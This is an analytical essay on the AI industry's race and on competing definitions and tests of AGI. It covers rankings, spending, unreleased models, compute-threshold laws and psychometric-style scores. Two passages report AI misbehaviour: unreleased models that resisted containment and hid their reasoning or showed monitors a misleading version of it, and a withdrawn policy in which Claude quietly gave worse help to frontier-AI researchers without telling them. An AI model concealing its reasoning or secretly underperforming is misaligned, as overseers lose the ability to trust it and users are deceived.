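| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 |

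The differences between neighboring models' scores are small. Epoch's range for GPT-5.2 Pro, from 150.2 to 162.8, covers every score in the table, so the order of neighboring models could easily be wrong. Release dates are stronger evidence that the companies are competing for the lead. In November 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new models within eleven days, and the following February Anthropic and OpenAI released new models on the same day. Between August 2025 and April 2026 OpenAI replaced its main model about every seven weeks. Companies that cared only about reaching a distant goal would have little reason to time their releases so closely to their rivals'.

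Spending is harder to compare, because the companies do not all publish it in the same detail. Anthropic had to disclose its finances in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Computing power was its largest operating expense in the second quarter, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The company had also committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future computing and infrastructure, which would last more than 24 years at the second quarter's rate of spending. Most of it is for contracts that start by 2027 and run for one to 20 years, so Anthropic evidently expects to use far more computing power than it does now.

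Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. He may have counted separately some data-center leases and deals with Elon Musk's SpaceX, which total about $246 billion in Forlini's article. On either figure, Anthropic has promised several times the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it had on hand. It can pay only if its revenue keeps growing fast. In the third quarter, revenue rose 45 percent to $16.8 billion.

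Anthropic would need the computing power whether it expected several times as many customers or planned to automate research, so the size of its bet does not show what the company is aiming for.

Some of the spending goes directly into building the next models. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart of what its researchers spend on coding agents, programs that write and run code by themselves. The median researcher used almost nothing in February 2026 and about $600 worth a day by late August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its own software. Neither figure measures how much faster research has become.

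The emphasis on coding could also serve several goals. Businesses pay for AI that writes software, coding makes up a quarter of the Intelligence Index, and AI research consists largely of writing and running code. A company would therefore train its models to program well whether it wanted customers, a high rank or an automated researcher.

### Models that stay inside

Public rankings mostly cover models that companies have released, and in 2026 the leading companies had stronger ones they had not released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its top model. Anthropic's staff used both heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and that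 Model 2 was a smaller advance than Mythos. But it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements.

By November the difference between public and private models seems to have been much larger. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

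Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release such models safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, but it also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

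Mills's sources are anonymous, and employees worried enough to talk to a reporter may not be typical. But some of the private models' abilities are public knowledge. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

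A public index therefore gives only a lower limit on the capability of each company's best model. The company with the best public model may not have the best model, and open models may lag by more than the index shows. If a company finishes a model three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release, the public gap is four months but the actual gap is seven. Chinese developers may also hold models back, which would offset some of the extra lag.

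If companies never released their strongest models, the public frontier would stop moving and open models would catch up with it. The measured gap would then shrink to nothing, even if the real gap were growing. So the fairly steady lag up to May 2026 is evidence that no company had yet gained a permanent lead, but a similar lag in 2027 would be weaker evidence.

### The frontier in law

Lawmakers have avoided some of this difficulty by defining the frontier by the computing used to train a model rather than by how the model ranks. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it, including later rounds. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes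 effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same two measures and the same revenue threshold.

Neither definition mentions AGI. A regulator can check a company's computing records and accounts, whereas a law that applied only to AGI would have the same problem with definitions as the Microsoft contract. Defining the frontier by training also means the law covers unreleased models. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

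The drawback is that a threshold based on computation can exclude a model that is more capable than one it covers. Epoch estimates, speculatively, that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. On those figures, Grok 4 is well over the legal threshold and GPT-5 is under it, although GPT-5 scored higher. Kimi K2.5 also scored slightly higher than Grok 4, with about a seventeenth of the computation that the law requires. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if any of its other models crossed the threshold. The threshold also stays the same until lawmakers change it, even though the frontier in the rankings moves every few weeks.

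### Customers or a lasting lead

Much of this conduct is what one would expect in any fast-moving industry. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026, as both companies prepared to sell shares, Anthropic updated its models to answer complaints about cost, data sharing and too many refusals. Customers can also leave quickly. When Anthropic refused some military uses of its models on safety grounds, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, neither of which depends on having a fixed endpoint.

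The rivals also do extensive business with one another. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, have invested in it, buy its models and compete with it. Musk's xAI also competes with Anthropic, yet his SpaceX has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. A company convinced that the first to automate AI research would win permanently should hesitate to rent a rival the computing power to do it. A minority stake in Anthropic would be poor compensation for permanent defeat, though an investor might see it as insurance.

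Yet Anthropic has told investors something close to the finish-line story. Its November 2026 presentation to them, which Willison transcribed, concerned effective compute, meaning physical computing power multiplied by gains from more efficient methods. With a fourfold "compute multiplier", 100 units of computing power can train a model that would otherwise need 400. In his section, co-founder Tom Brown described these multipliers as building on one another and hard for competitors to replicate, and predicted that Claude would eventually discover them by itself, so that their number would grow "faster and faster". Mowshowitz reads the share prospectus the same way. In his summary, the core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

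Both documents warrant some skepticism, because a presentation to investors is a sales pitch, and a prospectus lists every way the business might fail partly to protect the company from lawsuits. When Anthropic called for a pause in June, days after confidentially filing to go public, Scientific American reported that skeptics saw such warnings as business strategy. One of them, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote of a "hype train". The argument itself also has a gap, because a multiplier gives a lasting lead only if rivals cannot find or copy it.

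That same month, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would deliberately give less effective help to people working on frontier language models, for instance on the systems used to train them, and that users would not see when this happened. This decision is harder to explain as salesmanship. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models, which is ordinary commercial protection. Anthropic added the new limits for a different reason, which was that recent models could speed up their own development.

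Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objected that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for the work it would obstruct elsewhere. He argued that a company that wanted to slow self-improvement should do the reverse, and let everyone but itself use the model for that work. Anthropic withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers. The episode suggests that it was willing to degrade a product for a lead in automated research until the damage to its reputation became clear.

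How a firm uses its strongest models should be better evidence of its goal. A firm that wants customers has reason to sell its best model once it is safe and profitable, because rivals will soon match it. A firm that expects research gains to compound might keep a model it could safely sell and use it to develop the next one. At present, safety concerns make the two kinds of firm hard to tell apart. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of possible critical cybersecurity risks, while Anthropic said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers had jumped in late July, and Willison guesses that they had just gained access to Astra. If he is right, OpenAI lost sales through the delay but little of any research lead.

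A shortage of computing power would be a cleaner test, because a company would have to choose between serving customers and running experiments. An ordinary business might favor its researchers for a few months before a launch, but it would be much less likely to turn away profitable customers for years so that its researchers could keep running experiments.

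## Definitions of human-level intelligence and the objections to them

A race to AGI requires some idea of what would count as AGI. A company can try to stay at the frontier without defining it, because the frontier is wherever the best existing system is. Most definitions of AGI amount to "human level across cognitive tasks", which leaves open which humans, which tasks, what share of the tasks, and what tools and how much time are allowed.

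### Four choices and an invented system

Suppose testers give 100 cognitive tasks to Quill, an invented AI system. People do 70 of these for pay, such as drafting a lease or finding the fault in a program. The other 30 are rarely anyone's job, such as learning an unfamiliar board game or working out why a friend is upset. Quill does every task twice, once with a full day, web access and programming tools, and once with an hour and no tools. The people it is compared with work under the same conditions. The table gives the number of tasks on which Quill at least matches them.

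| Quill's competitor | With tools and a day | Without tools, in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The median adult | 88 | 61 |
| The median person skilled at the task | 64 | 38 |
| The 90th percentile of people skilled at the task | 27 | 9 |

If AGI means matching the median skilled person on more than half of the tasks, Quill qualifies with tools but not without them. If the comparison is with the median adult, it qualifies either way. At a required share of 90 percent, Quill fails even the easiest comparison, in which it has tools and is measured against the median adult. It passes that comparison if only paid tasks count, because 67 of its 88 successes are among the 70 paid tasks, a success rate of 96 percent. The comparison group, tool access, required share and set of tasks can each change whether Quill counts as AGI, even though its abilities stay the same.

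Published definitions vary in these ways. Genewein and colleagues use the median human as the standard, while *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult. One definition collected in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* requires AI to perform every cognitive skill "better than the smartest humans".

Even "median" is ambiguous, because it depends on which adults are counted. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Most adults cannot translate between Portuguese and English, so a system could match the median adult by producing nothing. It would have to translate decently to match the median adult who knows both languages. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless treat their median human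 as equivalent to the "Competent" level that Morris and colleagues defined.

The range of tasks that AGI is expected to do has shrunk over time. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI at first meant a machine that could do anything a person could, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed the definition to anything a person can do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable computer tasks.

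Tools complicate definitions of human-level intelligence. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay from AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a language model that plays mediocre chess by itself but can download a chess engine and play at a superhuman level. A person with a laptop could do the same, and if both players may use engines, the result of a game reveals very little about either of them.

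### A scale with no mark at human level

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoided the question of which humans by leaving people out of the definition altogether. They took intelligence to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a board game or a maze. Their measure is:

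Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π. An agent is any rule that chooses the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment μ.
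- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify giving simple ones more weight by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that favors simple patterns does well on average under these weights.

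An agent that acts at random gets a low score. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also gets a low score, because chess is a single environment with a small weight. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards would outscore Deep Blue, since it picks up simple regularities in almost every environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly, gets the highest score. It considers every computable explanation of its observations and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward.

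Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score on their measure of intelligence. They thought people might not score very high compared with some machine-learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing signals from the human senses.

The measure therefore gives a continuum. The formula does not refer to people, and the score a person would get has no special status in it. Genewein and colleagues use this as a reason not to set precise thresholds for AGI and superintelligence. Anyone who wanted to set a threshold at human level would have to measure people first.

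Nobody can do that exactly, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes a practical test hard to build. The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. K also depends somewhat on the programming language. Legg and Hutter expected the difference to be small for any reasonable language, but a ten-bit difference changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold.

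### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) rejected both the absolute scale and the practice of measuring intelligence by skill. Developers can make a program skilled at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice, so a high score may reflect their work and budget more than the program's intelligence. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how hard it was to generalize from that practice.

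His formula for generalization difficulty compares the shortest program that handles the practice situations perfectly with the shortest program that does well enough on the real test. The difficulty is the fraction of the second program that someone who already had the first would still have to write. It is zero if the practice solution works unchanged on the test, and close to one if it hardly helps.

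Suppose two players with the same prior knowledge learn a new card game, and one plays well after 20 hands while the other needs 20,000. Chollet would call the first more intelligent, even if they ended up equally good. Legg and Hutter's measure also favors quick learners, because they start collecting rewards sooner, but it does not penalize an agent for having knowledge of the game built in. By Chollet's standard, a model trained on most of the internet could do most office work and still be rather unintelligent.

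Chollet compares human intelligence with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna, and people can also swim across lakes and climb Mount Everest, but they could not survive on Venus. The mind is similarly adaptable within limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when psychologists asked them for the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

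François Chollet concludes that generality is a spectrum and is meaningful only relative to some range of tasks. He recommends human intelligence as the reference, because human tasks are the only range that researchers can meaningfully assess. His ARC-AGI puzzles are an attempt to test AI systems against that reference.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. A system's level is the performance it reaches on most cognitive tasks, although it may do better on some.

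| Level | Name | Performance on most tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all people |

Quill would be at level 2 with its tools and level 1 without them. In 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1, because these systems wrote short essays and simple code competently but were weaker at mathematics and getting facts right. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports the same rating for systems from about 2024.

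The levels cover only non-physical tasks, but these include learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help. A system qualifies if it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone lets it do them, because otherwise a law or a cautious customer could keep a capable system from counting as AGI.

The scheme usefully shows how far apart other definitions are. Morris and colleagues put Legg's early idea of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, at level 2 and the definition in OpenAI's charter at level 4. Two companies could therefore both announce AGI with systems two levels apart.

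The scheme is less precise about breadth. It has several grades of performance but only two of generality, "narrow" and "general", and "most tasks" could mean 51 percent of tasks or 95 percent. Its percentiles also require data on how well people perform the same tasks. Two and a half years later, Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, wrote that existing tests still did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with human performance.

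### The case that AGI has already arrived

In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued that the language models of the time were already AGI. They treated generality as the deciding criterion, and the models could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages, handle images as well as text, and pick up a new task from a few examples.

Agüera y Arcas gave a further reason to Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A language model, like a chess engine, trains on one narrow task. Its task, predicting the next word, is unusual because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that has mastered it can go on to an open-ended range of other tasks. Some patients who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess, but Agüera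 y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

Morris and colleagues agree that generality is essential but argue that it is not enough. They consider a model that can attempt any piece of code but often gets it wrong not yet general at a useful level. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should learn from much less text and use much less computing power, which is close to Chollet's view. Goertzel, who helped to popularize the term AGI, had been using GPT-6 Astra. He said that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His standard, creative work, is well above that of a median-person definition.

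This dispute is partly about words. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use "AGI" for the same systems that Morris and colleagues call "Emerging AGI", and the two sides largely agree about what those systems could do. But the choice of term affects what the competitors are racing for. If AGI arrived by 2023, several companies reached it at about the same time and none won anything permanent. The competitors would now be racing to improve performance, which has no obvious end.

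### Whether people are general

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that "human-level general intelligence" is a contradiction because human intelligence isn't general. Evolution fitted people to a small set of tasks, and people overlook other tasks because they can't do them. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, seems good at chess only by comparison with other people, since programs that are easy to write today play far better.

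Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had already answered this argument in December 2025, and Musk agreed with him. Hassabis said it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the kind that Legg and Hutter's formula measures. He argued that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

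Both points seem right, but neither weakens the case for AGI as a goal much, because someone who wants a machine to do what people do doesn't need it to solve every possible problem. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are quibbling about a word, and reply that the word misleads researchers into imitating people, when the most useful machines might do things that people cannot.

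Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists beat generalists, because a system with limited resources does better at a task when it can devote all of them to it. They would therefore use separate AIs to predict protein structures and to fold laundry. Evidence from 2026 is less favorable to this claim. Genewein and colleagues report that frontier models, which are broadly trained, have produced mathematical proofs, translated a 500,000-line program into another language, and discovered nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a generalist can succeed by dividing itself into specialized parts, but this makes their claim hard to refute.

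Their own goal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Their proposal answers some of the complaints about AGI, but it still compares AI with humans without specifying which humans. They also leave "useful" undefined, so they still have to choose the tasks.

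### A goal without a fixed comparator

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further. He argues that "human level" has no fixed meaning because people differ in ability, education, culture and access to tools. He also argues that a claim that a system is AGI is neither true nor false until the speaker names four things: a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power, time and tools. These are similar to the four choices above, except that he includes the human standard in the measure of performance.

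Majumdar also proves that a system that only just qualifies as AGI can lose that status after an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks, if the change adds tasks that it fails. He shows that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is AGI.

That last result is less damaging than it sounds, because testers need good evidence about one system, not a perfect method for all of them. Legg and Hutter had compared intelligence with randomness, where no test can rule out every hidden pattern in a string of digits, but statisticians check for many patterns and are usually satisfied. Legg and Hutter thought it better to define the ideal clearly and accept imperfect tests than to define intelligence by the tests that existed.

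A goal can also be useful without a precise boundary, at least while it is still far off. A driver leaving Madrid for Paris does not need to know which suburbs count as Paris. Likewise, a researcher in 2010 could aim for machines that think as well as people without deciding which percentile of human ability they had to match.

A vague definition of AGI is enough for choosing a direction, but not for judging when AGI has been reached, as the panel in the OpenAI and Microsoft contract would have had to do. It also makes it unclear where the race ends. Depending on the definition, AGI arrived by 2023 or has still not arrived, a spread of more than three years. Since rivals are only months behind the leaders, several competitors could reach AGI "first", each by its own definition.

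### Whether AGI is a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a system may soon meet some definition of AGI, but they deny that much would follow right away. They contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project, which had a clear goal because nobody could doubt whether a bomb had exploded. The bomb also had an immediate effect on the war. They argue that people could doubt whether AGI had been achieved, and that it would not have an immediate effect.

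Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that technology changes an economy only as people adopt it. Companies have to develop products, train workers and reorganize, and governments have to make rules. With electricity and computers, this took decades. People would also move to tasks that AI had not yet automated, so the meaning of "most economically valuable work" would keep changing. They expect the country that uses AI best to have the advantage, even if another country builds AGI first. They make a similar point about danger, distinguishing a system's capability, which is a property of the system itself, from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do.

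Narayanan and Kapoor also find a flaw in every type of definition. Definitions based on economic impact describe an AI's environment more than the AI itself. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it experiment on patients. Definitions based on human-like understanding refer to internal processes that nobody can observe well. Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to build systems that pass the tests without being very useful. They conclude that people could recognize AGI only in retrospect.

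"AGI Is Not a Milestone", published in May 2025, goes too far in claiming that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. At the time, a declaration by OpenAI would have triggered the AGI clause in its contract with Microsoft. That clause has since been removed.

A more serious difficulty is that adoption can be slow across an economy but very fast inside an AI company. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's new code, and this didn't require institutions such as hospitals or ministries to reorganize first. The argument for a finish line is about AI research, so it needs only fast adoption inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other obstacles to slow research, such as limited computing power, the time needed to collect real-world data, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. They admit that they could be wrong and recommend early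 warning systems for recursive self-improvement.

But they add that definitions of AGI do not capture this risk. A system could match people on most tasks and still be far from improving itself, or it could automate AI research while failing at much of what ordinary people do. I think this is their most important point about the race, because it means that reaching AGI, the supposed goal, may not bring the supposed reward. If the first company to automate AI research would gain a lasting lead, its rivals should watch for that milestone, which the term "AGI" describes poorly.

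### Who benefits from the term

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that AGI's vagueness helps the people who promote it. They say definitions tend to suit the finances of whoever offers them, and give the $100 billion profit threshold as one example. In their view, the promise of AGI also attracts private investment and public spending, and gives leaders a reason to put off present problems. They cite Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who said that AGI would solve climate change and that people therefore should not worry about AI's emissions. They also think such promises helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the US House of Representatives had just passed.

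The financial interests are real, but they cannot explain where the goal came from. Goertzel told Musser that during the lean years of the 1990s, people thought anyone who talked about building thinking machines was "a nutcase". Nor do those interests settle whether the goal is achievable. On that question, Hanna and Bender rely on the claim that a chatbot is proficient at one thing, predicting words. Agüera y Arcas accepts that premise but draws the opposite conclusion.

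They are more persuasive about how the term is used. They write that "AI" once suggested awesome power, until marketers overused it and "AGI" took its place. By that logic, "AGI" should lose its force too. A little over a year later, Altman was dismissing "AGI" as marketing, and several companies had made superintelligence their goal.

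## Tests of human cognitive abilities

Psychologists have measured people's mental abilities for more than a century, and AI researchers have begun to adapt their methods to find out how close AI is to human level. In September 2026, days after executives at OpenAI and Nvidia said AGI was here, the AGI Society wrote that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

The society published a table that compares GPT-6 Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and computer scientist Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, which requires machines to do the jobs people are paid to do. The society's only evidence on the imitation game came from older GPT models. OpenAI had reported Astra's scores in mathematics, computer use, software engineering and other fields, but some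 of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence remained untested.

The imitation game produces one overall result, whereas psychometric tests, which include IQ tests, measure many abilities separately and so can also show where a system is weak.

### The AGI Score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure whether an AI matches a well-educated adult. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. The theory relies on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who are good at rotating shapes mentally are usually also good at mazes, the two tests probably draw on a common ability.

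CHC arranges these abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as working out a rule from examples. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as visual processing. General intelligence is at the top, because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. Most major IQ tests now follow this scheme. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers had been arguing about general intelligence largely without using this work.

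Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth up to ten points, and define an AGI as a system that scores 100. The table shows a typical task for each ability and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
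| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a shape | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judge whether a shopper knows that the chips in a can are moldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarize a story that the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
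| Visual processing | Find the way out of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total was 30 points higher than GPT-4's. Reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19 of those points, while speed and both kinds of long-term memory account for none. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage because it could not keep anything it learned from one conversation to the next. It also got no points for avoiding invented facts. One test is to ask the model how Napoleon won his South African campaign, although he never fought there.

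These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the project's website listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a paper from November, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), still used the original study's scores. Neither includes a score for GPT-6 Astra or any other 2026 model. Anyone can score a newer model, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and leave the grading to human judgment, but two graders could reach different totals for the same system.

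*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises this approach for building on a century of test construction and for specifying which people it compares AI with. It also points out that the AGI Score leaves unclear whether a system only has to perform well when prompted or must also start work on its own. An employee who did excellent work but never started any without instructions would not seem fully competent.

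### Averaging a jagged profile

GPT-5's total of 57 percent is the average of its scores on the ten abilities, which are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 percent. A system that scored 57 percent on every ability would have the same total, but unlike GPT-5, it would write and calculate much worse than an educated adult and would remember yesterday's conversation fairly well.

In an ordinary average, high scores can make up for low ones. They do so much less in a geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. One of GPT-5's scores is zero, so its geometric mean is also zero. By this measure, GPT-5 made no progress over GPT-4, which is hard to believe because the mathematics score rose from 4 points to 10.

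In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and that an ordinary average hides failures. He uses a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so he replaces each zero with a millionth of the full score. He reports a result of 16 percent for GPT-5, using an earlier version of the scores that added up to 58. The same method gives 15 percent with the scores in the table. The result depends mostly on the replacement value, which is unrelated to GPT-5's abilities. With the scores in the table, replacing the zero with 1 percent of the full score would give 39 percent, and replacing it with a billionth would give 8 percent.

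Fourati's preferred measure averages the results of a range of formulas, from the ordinary average to ones stricter than the geometric mean. GPT-4 scores 7 percent on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24 percent. He finds 24 percent more realistic than 58 percent, partly because it is closer to GPT-5's results on a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, on which two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 percent. But those puzzles test one kind of reasoning, so the similarity to a score covering all ten abilities may be a coincidence. The measure still depends on the value used to replace zeros.

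The zero depends on how one divides the mind into abilities. Older versions of CHC treat storing and retrieving memories as a single ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and weighted the two equally, GPT-5 would have scored 20 percent for long-term memory, leaving nine abilities and no zeros. Its ordinary average would have risen only slightly, to 61, but its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to 54. GPT-5 also scored zero on some narrower skills, such as visual reasoning, but these zeros aren't visible in its scores for broad abilities.

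The right formula depends on whether one ability can substitute for another. A programmer can paste an entire codebase into a model's working memory, and for an afternoon's work it hardly matters that the model won't retain the code the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and break down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, the ordinary average overstates a model's ability on long projects but may be reasonable for short ones.

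A system with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90, and a company could present it as nearly an AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

### The median and the 99th percentile

Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proposed a different list of abilities in March 2026. Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. They left speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but they recommend measuring it separately.

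The choice of which abilities to list probably affects which systems look general. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points on the AGI Score from knowledge, literacy and mathematics. None of these is a separate faculty in the DeepMind scheme, where knowledge of facts is only one part of memory. Attention, metacognition and social cognition, which have no separate category in the AGI Score, each count as much as memory in the DeepMind scheme. A model whose main strength is what it has read would lose some of its advantage there.

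Burnell and colleagues want test designers to keep the tasks private, so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party to check the tasks and the results. A large sample of adults would do the same tasks as the AI under the same conditions. Everyone in the sample would have at least the equivalent of a high-school education, but the sample would otherwise represent the population. Testers would then calculate what percentage of these people the AI outperforms in each faculty.

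Under this scheme, a system below the median in even one faculty has a significant weakness, however well it does in the other nine, which avoids the problem of averaging. The standard is also harder to meet than it sounds, because half of the sample is above the median in any one faculty but far fewer people are above it in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would be. People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, so the real share is higher, but a system that reached the median in all ten would still be more rounded than a typical adult.

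In a sample of 1,000 people, there may be nobody who reaches the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, because the top ten people in reasoning are mostly not the top ten in social cognition. A system that reached that level in every faculty would match nearly every person in the sample at whatever that person does best. Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny, because even a representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

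Many systems could fall between these two standards. For example, a system might reason better than everyone in the sample but pay attention only slightly better than average. It would pass the median test and fail the other, despite being superhuman in at least one respect.

Burnell and colleagues illustrated the method with hypothetical systems because many of the tests did not exist yet. They found large gaps in the tests available for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. So no company could have used the scheme in September 2026 to show that its model had reached even the human median.

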